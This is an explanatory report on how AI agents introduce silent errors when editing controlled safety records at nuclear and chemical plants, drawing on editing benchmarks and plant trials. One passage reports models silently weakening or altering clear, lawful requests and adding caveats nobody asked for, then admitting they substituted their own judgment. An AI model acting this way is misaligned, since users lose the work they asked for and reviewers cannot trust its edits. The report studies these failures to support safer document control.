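# Keeping safety-critical records intact when AI agents edit engineering documentation

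## What safety records are for and how AI agents edit them

Safety records describe a hazardous plant, such as a nuclear power station or a chemical works, and give the reasons for thinking it safe enough to run. Engineers consult them before they change anything, operators use them to keep equipment within its limits, and regulators read them before granting a licence. Most of these people did not do the original calculations and will not repeat them, so they act on the numbers in the records.

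Companies have begun to offer AI tools for this paperwork. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon has launched NIVA, an AI assistant for commercial nuclear plants. A tool that only answers questions doesn't change the records, but an AI agent can. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as opening, editing and saving files. It can update a procedure in minutes, but it can also introduce a silent error, such as a changed number or a dropped condition in a document that still looks normal.

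### One pump and its paperwork

An invented example shows how the records fit together. A plant has a cooler that needs a steady supply of water. One pump provides it, and a standby pump starts automatically if the water pressure drops to 6.2 bar gauge, meaning 6.2 bar above atmospheric pressure. This pressure is the standby pump's setpoint.

The cooler needs at least 5.5 bar. The pressure switch may read up to 0.3 bar too high, which would make the standby pump start late, and the pressure falls another 0.2 bar while the pump gets up to speed. The lowest setpoint that works is therefore 5.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 6.0 bar, and the engineers added 0.2 bar of margin to get 6.2 bar. This calculation assumes that only one cooler is in service. With two, the pressure would fall faster while the pump was starting.

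"Keep the pressure at the cooler at 5.5 bar or more" is a requirement, a statement of what the equipment has to achieve. The design basis is the set of functions a component must perform and the values that bound its design, which here means supplying one cooler at no less than 5.5 bar when the running pump fails. The US Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the department's nuclear facilities, uses the term more broadly, for the inputs, calculations and outputs of a design taken together. It adds that the design basis explains why a requirement has its particular value. That explanation matters to anyone who later wants to change the value, because an engineer who finds only "6.2 bar" on a drawing cannot tell that 6.1 would still work and 5.9 would not.

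From the calculation the number spreads. A drawing of the pipes and instruments shows it beside the pressure switch. The calculation and the drawing are design records, the documents that define the equipment and justify its dimensions and limits. A technician following the test procedure lowers the pressure slowly and checks that the switch trips at 6.2 bar. The number turns up again in the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One step in that argument is that the cooler keeps its water when the running pump fails, because the standby pump starts at 6.2 bar, and the evidence for that step is the calculation. (The nearest American counterpart of a safety case, at the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities, is the documented safety analysis.)

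Four copies is low for a real plant. The Department of Energy requires a thorough review to find every document a change affects, and it lists equipment databases, operating and maintenance procedures, and training lesson plans among those people sometimes overlook.

Plants restrict changes to these documents because so much depends on them. A controlled document has an owner, a revision number and a formal change process, and staff may work only from the most recently approved version. The baseline is the approved version against which someone compares a change. A trace link is a recorded connection between two items, such as the setpoint on the drawing and the calculation that supports it. If the calculation changes, an engineer can use trace links to find which other pages have to change too. The department's standard does not use the term "trace link", but it calls for a database that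 serves much the same purpose by connecting each component with its requirements, its design basis and its documents. These practices are part of configuration management, the process that keeps design requirements, the physical plant and its documents consistent.

### Rewriting a file and patching it

An agent can change a file by rewriting the whole file with the change included, or by sending a patch, which is an instruction to alter one stated place and leave everything else alone. Programmers' tools offer both methods. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of 13 coding agents, found that five share a patching method in which the model supplies the exact old text and the new text to replace it with. Two others, Gemini CLI and Cline, combine a similar search-and-replace tool with one that writes whole files. These tools handle plain text. Many engineering records are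 drawings or database entries, for which an agent would need other tools, and there is much less evidence about those tools.

When an AI agent rewrites a document, the model generates every sentence again instead of copying it. It can therefore introduce errors into numbers that nobody wanted to change. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) gives an example from scientific manuscript editing. A rewrite of a whole block repaired an invented citation but also changed "12 layers" to "16 layers" two lines above, in an unrelated sentence. The manuscript still compiled into a clean PDF. Yang scripted the rewrite to behave this way, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't measure how often a live model makes it.

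Rewriting a file also destroys other people's work if they have changed the file since the agent read it. *RevGuard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to retitle a paper. After the agent reads the file, but before it finishes, one of the human authors rewrites a passage elsewhere in the paper. The agent then saves its older copy with the new title, overwriting the author's changes. Because the title is right and the document compiles, checking the result against the request or compiling it does not reveal the loss.

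Patching avoids most of this because the model doesn't have to reproduce the untouched text, but it can fail to find the right place to edit. Anthropic's *Text editor tool*, the documentation for its Claude models' editing tool, requires the old text to match the file exactly, including spaces. If the text matches nowhere or in several places, the agent should get an error message and can try again with more context. Anthropic leaves the check for a single match, along with making backups, to the developer who builds the application.

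*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) took 640 edits to Python program files, fixed the correct result of each in advance, and tested only whether the edit reached its target. Patches that located their target by exact quotation either worked or failed with an error, as long as the software refused ambiguous matches. When the software took the first match instead, about 2% of the edits went to the wrong place with no warning. Patches that used line numbers silently corrupted 99.1% of files if the file had shifted by a single line since the agent read it. Edits that named a function sometimes changed another function of the same name. Plant documents often contain similar duplicates. A procedure for pumps A and B may contain the sentence "Confirm that the switch trips at 6.2 bar" once for each pump, in that order. If the software takes the first match, a patch meant for pump B will change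 the sentence for pump A.

The safest format to apply may not be the one that models write best. Althoubi found no silent failures with the "unified diff", a format that quotes the unchanged lines around an edit. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that models make markedly more mistakes when they write edits in that style, apparently because of the unchanged lines. It also found that search-and-replace patches can fail to apply when the file contains the symbols that mark where the patch begins and ends.

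An agent that has a patching tool will not necessarily use it for every edit. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave several OpenAI models access to tools for reading files, writing files and running code, so that the models could make targeted changes with code. The models still wrote out much of the text themselves. GPT 5.4, the strongest of the group, relied on code in 45% of cases, and the older GPT 4.1 in only 10%.

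An agent's report of success is also not good evidence that the file is right. *Inside the Scaffold* describes an agent called Agentless, which has a mode where the model receives the message "File is successfully edited" after every edit, whatever the edit contained. The software applies the changes afterwards, and the model never sees the result. This shortcut is reasonable in a research tool that tests its patches later, but when a document has no tests to run, someone would have to open the file to check it.

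### The kinds of error

The pump's records are enough to show the main ways in which an edit can go wrong.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence limiting the setpoint to one cooler in service disappears from the procedure. |
| Altered value | 6.2 bar becomes 5.2 bar, which is less than the cooler needs. |
| Altered unit or condition | "6.2 bar gauge" becomes "6.2 bar absolute", which is only about 5.2 bar gauge. |
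| Broken trace link | The reference in the safety case now leads to the calculation for a different pump. |
| Edit based on an outdated version | The agent saves its copy of revision 4 over revision 5 and wipes out a colleague's new test tolerance. |
| Change outside the request | Asked to correct the name of the pump's maker, the agent also rewords the start-up steps. |
| Unsupported addition | The sentence "A test in 2019 confirmed the setpoint" appears, though no such test took place. |

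The categories overlap. Working from an outdated version can cause a deletion or an altered value. A change outside the request can also fall into any of the other categories, or it can be harmless.

Deletions are probably the easiest errors to spot, because they leave a gap and a shorter file, but they seem to be typical of weak models. Laban and colleagues separated lost content from content that was still present but wrong, and found that the strongest models they tested did most of their damage by corrupting content. A reader has no reason to question a wrong number that appears in the same place and format as the right one.

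A checker also has to interpret units to tell harmless edits from harmful ones. In the recipes that Laban and colleagues used as one of their test domains, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg leaves the amount the same, while changing it to 800 g ruins the dish. Software that compares the text character by character flags both edits. For the pump, 620 kilopascals is the same pressure as 6.2 bar, so an agent can convert the unit without changing the value. Replacing "gauge" with "absolute" leaves the digits as they were but shifts the pressure by more than the whole margin.

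Outdated versions are also a wider problem at a plant than in a shared manuscript. The Department of Energy allows a limited backlog of approved changes that have not yet been added to a document, and asks that users be told about these changes whenever they request a copy. An agent that opens the latest revision without checking for pending changes may therefore be working from superseded information.

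None of these errors requires bad intent, and the subject here is accidental error. Chen and colleagues and Althoubi both assume that the agents they study may be careless, confused or out of date, but are not trying to deceive anyone. Under that assumption, quite simple checks can catch errors because the agent is not trying to evade them. A saboteur could study the same checks and work around them, so stopping one takes a different kind of security measure.

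### Integrity and correctness

A record can lack integrity, correctness or both. Integrity means that someone authorised every change to the record, and correctness means that the record's contents are true of the design or the plant. The two are easy to confuse because a bad edit often damages both.

Suppose the engineer who chose the pump's setpoint of 6.2 bar assumed that the pressure switch had an error of 0.3 bar, when the error was really 0.6. The lowest safe setpoint is then 6.3 bar, so 6.2 is too low. An agent that edits the file without changing that number preserves the record's integrity, but the record has been wrong since the first day. Real plants have this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2000, found that original design errors were the most common cause of the design-basis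 problems that plants reported in 1997.

A correct edit can also leave the records inconsistent with each other. Say the plant fits a new switch, and the engineers recalculate the setpoint and raise it to 6.5 bar. The agent updates the calculation, the drawing and the safety case accurately and with approval, but nobody asked it to update the test procedure, which still gives the old setpoint of 6.2 bar. At the next test, a technician follows the procedure and sets the new switch back to 6.2. Comparing the procedure with its baseline wouldn't reveal the problem, because the procedure hasn't changed. Patching is especially prone to this, since a good patch changes exactly one place.

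A correct edit can also cause problems, though less obviously. While working on something else, an agent finds the setpoint misprinted on a drawing as 2.6 bar and corrects it to 6.2. The drawing is now right, but nobody authorised the change, so nobody asked whether a technician had already set the switch to 2.6. A formal change request would probably have led someone to check.

Integrity and correctness need different checks. Software can test integrity by comparing the edited file with its baseline and the list of approved changes, which requires no knowledge of the equipment. Chen and colleagues built checks of this kind and state that these checks do not establish factual correctness. To check correctness, someone has to redo the calculation or carry out a walkdown, an inspection that compares the installed equipment with the documents. If a walkdown finds a mismatch, an engineer still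 has to work out whether to change the document or the equipment.

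## Controlled experiments on AI document editing

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues published in April 2026, provides the most detailed measurements of how much language models damage documents while editing them. They collected real files from 52 kinds of professional work, including accounting ledgers, crystallography data, music notation and subtitles, and built 310 small workspaces around them. Each workspace contains a document a few pages long (2,000 to 5,000 tokens), five to ten editing tasks, and some related files that the tasks don't require. Nineteen models did the editing, including OpenAI models ranging from a November 2024 version of GPT 4o to GPT 5.4 from March 2026.

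### One round trip through a ledger

Grading an edit normally requires a correct answer to compare it with, and preparing thousands of these is expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. An edit followed by its inverse is called a round trip, and it restores the original document if the model makes no mistakes.

One of the documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The first instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. The second is to merge those files back into a single ledger in date order. The model carries out the second instruction in a new session, with only the split files to work from.

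If the model copies a $45 payment as $54 during the split, the merge carries the error back into the ledger, where a comparison with the original exposes it. If the model drops a payment during the split, the merge cannot recover it. But if the model puts a taxi fare in the food file and otherwise copies it correctly, merging by date returns the fare to its proper place, and the ledger can get full marks even though the split was wrong. The score therefore measures how well the content survives a pair of edits, and a model can score well without having done what it was asked. When the score is low, it is also unclear from the score alone which of the two edits caused the damage.

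In the main experiment each document went through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The score after *k* edits is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

where *s* is the original document, *ŝ* is the version that has come back after *k* edits, and sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. The results below multiply this by 100.

Most of the work went into the similarity measure. For each of the 52 domains, the researchers wrote a parser, which turns the file into structured data, and a scoring rule, which compares the data before and after editing. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. The rule ignores harmless differences, such as reordered ingredients. The researchers also tested each rule by removing pieces of a document. Removing 3 of 10 blocks, for instance, had to lower the score to 70 or below.

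A model that returned the document untouched would earn a perfect score. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits by whether the model had attempted the task. It classified 93.8% as at least partial attempts. In about one in six cases, the model had done only part of the task. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse than a complete one, so the scores may be slightly too high.

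### What 20 edits did

All 19 models lost content, and on average they lost half of it. The table gives the April 2026 scores of the three best models and, for comparison, GPT 4o. A large failure here is a single round trip that lowers the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure by edit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
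| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Individual documents typically stayed almost intact through several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, although the averages suggest a steady decline. These large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. The better models had fewer of them, and had them later.

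This pattern means that a supervisor who checks only an agent's early work can miss large failures. In 86% of GPT 5.4's runs, the first round trip of two edits passed without a large failure, but more than half of the runs had one by the end.

The remaining fifth of the loss is also important, because the scores measure how much of the content survives, not how much harm an error could do. If a recipe has ten ingredients and each counts equally, one wrong quantity lowers the score by at most four points, which is too little to count as a large failure. In a plant procedure with 200 values, changing a standby pump's setpoint from 6.2 bar to 5.2 might lower the score by less than one point, but engineers would call it a serious error.

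Weak and strong models also fail differently. Laban and colleagues estimated how much of the loss came from missing content by counting items before and after. If a model is given 100 ledger entries, returns 95 and scores 80, the missing entries account for 5 of the 20 lost points and the other 15 count as corruption. By this measure, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The count misses a deletion if the model also adds a made-up entry, because the total stays the same. When the researchers labelled failures by type instead, the contrast was smaller, and deletions made up 28% to 43% of each model's failures. On either measure, a check that only counts lines or entries would miss most of what the best models get wrong.

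Python code was the exception. After 20 edits, 17 of the 19 models scored 98 or more on it, the level at which Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, repetitive and heavily structured files survived better than ordinary prose, and files with many numbers did slightly better than files with few. These effects were small, but they suggest that an agent may be less likely to damage an equipment list than the written argument of a safety case, where a condition can take up just half a sentence.

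### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip. If it had kept the same share every time, the score after ten round trips would have been

100 × 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 56.

The actual score was 71.5. The model lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip, 3.2% of what was left in the fifth and 0.8% in the tenth. It can't have learned from earlier edits, since each edit took place in a fresh session.

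Part of the explanation is that most workspaces have fewer than ten editing tasks, so later round trips repeat earlier ones, and an edit tends to do less damage to a document that has already been through it. Laban and colleagues tested this on one workspace in each of 50 domains. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1 when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, compared with 66.9 when the edits varied.

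But repetition can't explain the whole slowdown, because the loss was already shrinking during the first five round trips, when nearly every edit was new. Differences between documents probably matter too. If half the documents were immune to damage and the other half lost 11.4% in every round trip, the average after one round trip would be 94.3, as it was for GPT 5.4. After ten, the immune half would still score 100 and the fragile half about 30, for an average of 65. The fragile documents would still lose 11.4% each time, but the average would fall more slowly than a constant rate predicts, because they would have less and less left to lose. The real mixture is more complicated, and the paper doesn't separate this effect from repetition.

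Compounding the damage from one edit is therefore a poor way to forecast the damage from 20, at least for an average over mixed documents. Documents can still be damaged after the curve flattens. When Laban and colleagues continued some runs to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, to 58.7. They also suspect that the losses would have been greater if every workspace had offered ten different tasks. Varied tasks seem closer to the work at a plant, where engineers revise a record for a new reason each time.

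### Long files, irrelevant files and tools

Longer documents scored much lower in a separate experiment with GPT 5.4 on five kinds of list-like document. After 20 edits, files of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 and files of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. The gap was much smaller after the first round trip (97.3 and 90.1). Ten thousand tokens is still short for an engineering document, and testing an agent with one or two edits on a short extract would make it look much safer than it is.

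The irrelevant files also lowered GPT 5.4's final score, from 77.8 without them to 71.5 with them. Laban and colleagues had already screened out files that could interfere with the task or that a model might confuse with the document itself. A plant's folders contain the kind of files this screening removed, such as last year's revision of the same procedure or the procedure for the pump next door.

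The most disputed result is that models did worse with tools. In the main experiment, the model received the files as text and wrote out the new versions in full. When Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models tools for handling files and running code, all four scored lower, by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

One likely reason is that the toolset had no search-and-replace command, and the models often rewrote whole files instead of making small changes with code. The experiment shows that access to files and a programming language doesn't make an agent careful. It provides little evidence about agents whose software forces them to make small patches.

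Limited evidence suggests that patches would help. Yang showed readers 16 pairs of edited manuscripts. In each pair, one version came from a small patch and the other from rewriting the section, and both repaired the fault. When the facts had to stay the same, readers preferred the patched version in all 16 pairs. The comparison used reference patches, so it doesn't show how often a live model would write a good one.

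### Is the test realistic?

DELEGATE-52 may well exaggerate the danger of using AI for a routine correction to one value. Its tasks include inverse edits so that the results can be scored. A model might split a ledger and merge it again, then repeat similar exercises ten times, which nobody does at work. Many of the tasks also reorganise a whole document, whereas a typical change to a plant record touches a few lines. GPT 5.2 did somewhat worse on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying than on tasks that involved local changes to text. In single round trips, it averaged 94.0 on tasks with one kind of operation and 82.6 on tasks that combined five.

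Microsoft, which employs the researchers and sells AI tools for office work, made a similar case in May 2026. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of task success or of what users get out of the software. It puts the loss for strong models over 20 edits at roughly 19 to 34%, which fits the five best models in the paper, and at less than 1% for Python. It adds that the simple toolset doesn't represent commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps, specialised tools and human oversight. This is plausible, but the note gives no data on how much those safeguards help, so a buyer would still have to test the particular product.

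Other simplifications made the test easier than real editing. The documents were short, and each editing session began with a clear request. The instructions were complete and unambiguous, whereas real users leave things out and change their minds.

There is also evidence that edits can cause damage when they are not meant to be reversed. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave models essays that people had written in 2021, before chatbots were common, and asked for revisions based on expert feedback. In one condition, the model was restricted to correcting grammar. Even then, the revisions changed the meaning significantly, and the changes tended to push different essays in the same direction. The paper compares drafts using sentence embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers and can reflect changes in style as well as substance.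 The essays also contained no setpoints, so the study did not test whether models alter them. Still, a plant might easily ask an agent to correct the grammar and change nothing else, and the result is a reason to compare the versions afterwards.

### Using a second model as the checker

A plant might try to find these errors by having another model compare the document before and after editing. Laban and colleagues tested a similar method. They asked GPT 5.4 to rate, from 0 to 100, how well each of 9,851 documents from the editing runs preserved the meaning of the original, then compared the ratings with their parsers' scores.

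They compared the model's ratings with the parser scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the documents identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.63 across the whole sample, but many of those documents were easy to judge because large parts had disappeared. Among the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, the correlation fell to 0.47, so the model's ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the parser scores. Simple measures of textual overlap, which don't account for meaning, reached about 0.40.

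The kind of mistake each method makes matters more than the correlation. AI judges tended to give high marks to documents that looked like the original but contained consequential errors, while character-by-character comparison penalised harmless changes. For a safety record, the second fault is much less serious, because an engineer can dismiss a false alarm but won't look for an error that the checker has passed.

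The experiment is a limited guide to AI checking in general. GPT 5.4 gave each document one overall score, and a model might do better if told to list every changed number. The parsers are also imperfect and may have caused some of the disagreement. Even so, asking a model to confirm that two versions "mean the same" looks like a poor safeguard.

### Word, Excel and PDF files

DELEGATE-52 consists of plain text, but engineers keep much of their work in office files, which contain things a printed page doesn't show, such as formulas, hidden sheets and links between headings. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) tested 12 models on 210 tasks with Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. The DocOps benchmark has four levels: 50 tasks with a single edit each, 40 that combine several edits in one file, 60 longer jobs on one complex file, and 60 that draw on several files.

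The scoring is stricter than in DELEGATE-52, because an agent either passes a task or fails it. A program written for each task opens the finished file and checks that the requested change is there, that the file's internal structure is sound and that certain other parts are unchanged. Runs that crash or exceed the time limit also count as failures, so the failure rate doesn't measure silent errors alone.

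GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate, completing 67.1% of the tasks in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with written instructions for handling each file type. GPT-5.4 passed 66.2% in the same setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6's best result was 55.2%, in Anthropic's Claude Code without the extra instructions.

The software around the model greatly affected pass rates. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 13.8% when it was given only a fixed menu of document commands. This supports the critics of DELEGATE-52's tool experiment, since a result from one simple toolset doesn't carry over to others. A plant therefore can't judge an agent by its model alone. The written instructions had mixed effects, and some models did worse with them.

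Agents did worse on longer jobs. GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of the single-edit tasks but 23.7% of the tasks with several files. Those figures average over every setup the researchers used for it, including the weak one, so its best setup presumably did better at both levels. Pass rates fell most steeply for spreadsheets. Averaged across the models, Excel tasks had the highest pass rate of the four formats at the first level and the lowest, 5.8%, at the third. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to dependencies between the parts of a workbook, through which one local error can spread. PDF pages are more self-contained, and agents passed 23.3% of the third-level PDF tasks.

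The researchers sorted the failures into three kinds:

- **Losing track of the document.** The agent makes each edit but forgets the state of the whole. In one PDF task it edited individual pages and left outdated or misplaced ones in the final file.
- **Accepting a result that only looks right.** The agent produces a plausible file without checking how it works underneath. In one spreadsheet, key cells had missing or incorrect formulas although the numbers on display looked reasonable. This was the most common kind.
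- **Destructive editing.** The agent gets the visible change by breaking the file's structure. A PowerPoint table looked corrected on the slide, while the real table underneath was not properly updated.

An AI agent can damage a calculation sheet without changing any number on the page. The sheet for the standby pump should calculate the setpoint by adding the cooler's 5.5 bar, the switch error of 0.3, the pressure drop of 0.2 and the margin of 0.2, for a total of 6.2 bar. If an agent replaces that formula with the typed number 6.2, the value is still correct, and a reviewer comparing printouts that day would find nothing wrong. But if an engineer later learns that the switch error is really 0.6 and enters the new figure, the sheet will still show 6.2 when the setpoint should be 6.5.

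A human expert inspected 128 of the checking programs' verdicts and agreed with 122. Three of the six disagreements were files that the program had passed and the expert would have failed. In another test, the researchers deliberately damaged 36 correct files in 180 ways, and the programs detected 174 of the faults. Each program was written for one known task by people who knew what had to stay the same, so a plant that wanted equally good checks would have to write that down for every change.

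### Evidence on newer models

AI companies have since released stronger models than any that Laban or Jiang and their colleagues tested, and there seems to be no published rerun of DELEGATE-52 on them. Scores would probably be higher now, since OpenAI's models went from 14.7 to 71.5 on the benchmark in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4. If progress continued at a similar pace, the April 2026 figures are a poor estimate of how much today's models damage a document. The same kinds of failure will probably persist even as the scores change.

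Two benchmarks from November 2026 test edits to Word files. *WordEval* (2026) covers eight agent systems and found that many still struggled with single edits. Even the strongest scored lower when a task combined several edits in one document. The test documents are artificial, each built to isolate particular features of Word, so the scores don't predict performance on ordinary office files. *WordInferBench* (2026) is useful mainly for its method. It scores the requested change separately from everything else, and an edited file passes the preservation check only if the software finds no differences in the parts it examines outside the target. This suits controlled documents much better than an average similarity score, under which a file can lose a setpoint and still score 99.

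More capable models can also weaken or alter what a user asked for without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, December 2026) measured how often 15 models did this on 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, did it in 42.8% and 29.7% of cases. The combined rate for the other 13 models was 5.8%, although Gemini 4 Neon reached 13.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol 12.4%. AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes made by Claude models, and in about three quarters of cases the model acknowledged that it had substituted its own judgment.

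The test measured departures from the request rather than damage to the rest of a file, so its figures do not update those from DELEGATE-52. They do show a gap in a common check. Comparing a file with its baseline shows where the text has changed, but reviewers expect a difference in a passage that was supposed to change. If an engineer asks for a test interval of 12 months and the agent writes "12 months or sooner where practicable", the reviewer can catch the extra words only by comparing the edit with the request.

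### The distance from a plant's records

Neither DELEGATE-52 nor DocOps includes a real safety case or a document under formal change control. An agent in these tests has no revision number to check, no approved changes waiting to go into the document and no person who must sign the result. It also works alone, so it can't overwrite a colleague's work. That is the problem that concerns Chen and colleagues, who cite DELEGATE-52 as part of the motivation for their own checks.

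The tests also specify which files the agent must produce or change. At a plant, finding those files is often the hard part, and overlooking a single test procedure can leave the records contradicting one another. The multi-file tasks in DocOps come closest to this situation and had the lowest pass rates, but they use compact files that the researchers made for the tests.

Almost no controlled experiments have tested AI editing of engineering drawings. Laban and colleagues ran a small trial of nine image-editing models on six photographs, with edits such as changing the season and repainting a scene in the style of Van Gogh. After 20 edits, the best scores were around 30. An engineer would more likely edit a drawing in design software than have a model regenerate the image, so the trial is little more than a warning against regenerating drawings.

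The studies also lack a useful human comparison. Laban and colleagues report no score for people doing the same 20 edits. People also miscopy numbers and paste from old versions, so without such a score a plant can't tell whether an agent would damage its records more or less than the staff who edit them now.

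## Trials of AI tools on nuclear safety documents

US nuclear plants already use AI to search their records, and researchers have tried using it to draft new ones. There seems to be no published trial of AI editing existing records at a nuclear plant. These three uses carry different risks. A search tool doesn't change the records, so a mistake does harm only if someone relies on the wrong answer. People expect to review the new text a drafting tool produces, but an editing agent changes text that people have already approved and may not read closely again.

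### Search at Diablo Canyon

In November 2024, Atomic Canyon announced that it had installed its Neutron Enterprise software at Diablo Canyon, California's only remaining nuclear plant. World Nuclear News describes it as reportedly the first generative AI system on site at a US nuclear plant. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the software answers workers' typed questions by searching the plant's private servers. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, hopes to cut search times from hours to seconds.

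Atomic Canyon piloted its NIVA AI assistants for six months with early users including Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. It then offered them across the US fleet in August 2026. By October, suppliers had offered AI tools to nearly all 94 US reactors and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

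### One chapter drafted in Idaho

The most detailed trial of AI drafting took place at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used an unfinished Microsoft product, the Generative AI for Permitting Solution Accelerator, to write one chapter of a preliminary documented safety analysis. This kind of document describes a facility as designed, analyses its hazards and possible accidents, and sets out how its operators will manage safety. The analysis was for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor of generic design inside DOME, a real test site that can host experimental reactors of up to 20 megawatts of heat.

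The researchers chose the source documents in advance, including descriptions of DOME's systems, engineering calculations and a hazards evaluation. They gave the tool an outline and a prompt for each section. The tool divided the documents into chunks, found the chunks that best matched each prompt, and passed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote the text. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model relevant passages so that it doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training. The researchers also connected the tool to the laboratory's project database.

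The evaluation had three parts:

- The researchers had ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write one section of the chapter from the same prompt, and compared the results with the Microsoft tool's version.
- They changed five of the tool's retrieval settings, one at a time, and looked at how the same section changed.
- They asked nuclear safety analysts to review the tool's whole chapter.

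### The leak-rate error

The section they compared describes the facility's major structures, including the containment building, which keeps radioactive material in. Engineers test such a building by pumping it up to a set pressure and measuring how fast air escapes. DOME's design document sets a limit of 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at 10 psig (pounds per square inch gauge). The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, which is nearly double the real figure and had no support in any source document. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both gave 5,500.

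The mistake is on the unsafe side, because a building that leaked 8,000 cubic centimetres per second would fail the real test but pass one based on the draft.

A reader would have little reason to question the sentence. It names the right quantity, unit and test pressure, correctly presents the number as an upper limit, and describes the result as "leak-tight performance". Few people know from memory how much air this building may leak, and 10,500 looks as plausible as 5,500. A reviewer has to check the number against the design document to find the error.

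Other errors were easier for an expert to notice. One analyst objected to the chapter's power figure of 600 megawatts, which is 30 times what DOME can host. Sinha Roy and colleagues do not report whether the analysts' copy contained the wrong leak rate, so the trial doesn't show whether the analysts would have caught it.

A simple program might have caught the error by checking that every number in the draft appears in the source documents, but it would miss a real number copied from the wrong system.

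### The experts' comments and the 50% estimate

The analysts found the chapter incomplete, wordy and repetitive. It described features that the reactor did not have, such as boric acid control and an emergency core cooling system, and it omitted important facts about the facility. It gave few numbers and no tables. The text still contained pieces of the prompts and of conversations between the tool's AI agents.

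Some of these faults came from the setup. The software that retrieved the source text could not process tables or images, which held many of the missing details. A feature for checking the whole document was not working. The researchers had written the prompts without the analysts' help. Some reactor values were missing because nobody had finalised them.

Even so, the analysts estimated that starting from this draft could save about 50% of the time needed to write the analysis by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues later call this saving "demonstrated", but they report no timed comparison. They also don't say how many analysts made the estimate or how much time it allowed for checking.

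Checking could use up much of the time an AI draft saves. Suppose a chapter takes 100 hours to write by hand and 50 hours with an AI draft. If the chapter contains 200 numbers and tracing each one to its source takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes another 50 hours. Numbers written by hand need checking too, but an author who copied a value from a design document already knows its source.

### What the Idaho trial can show

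The researchers scored the three versions of the section from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Units and technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

These scores are judgements about one section of one chapter for one facility. The researchers did not publish a count of errors, so the leak rate could be the only wrong number in the section or one of several. A tool could also score high for correctness and still omit important content. ChatGPT scored 5 but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when conditions become abnormal.

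Getting one number right is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model copied each number correctly 99% of the time, it would almost certainly pass a test on a single leak rate. In a chapter with 200 numbers, the chance of at least one error would be

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%,

assuming that the errors are independent.

The comparison also can't separate the effects of the models from those of the software around them. GPT-4o ran inside Microsoft's tool, which may have selected the wrong chunks, while the other two models ran in their makers' chatbots. The trial did not run a newer model in the Microsoft tool. Sinha Roy and colleagues mainly blame GPT-4o, and they may be right, but the software made a very large difference in the DocOps tests.

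GPT-4o was already an old model when the Idaho report came out. OpenAI had released it in May 2024, and Microsoft had scheduled its retirement from the government cloud for March 2026, a month after the report. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how often current models make such mistakes, but it shows that a nuclear organisation may be using a much older model than the public can use. Only GPT-4 models were approved for writing text in the laboratory's government cloud, although GPT-5.2 had been on sale since December 2025.

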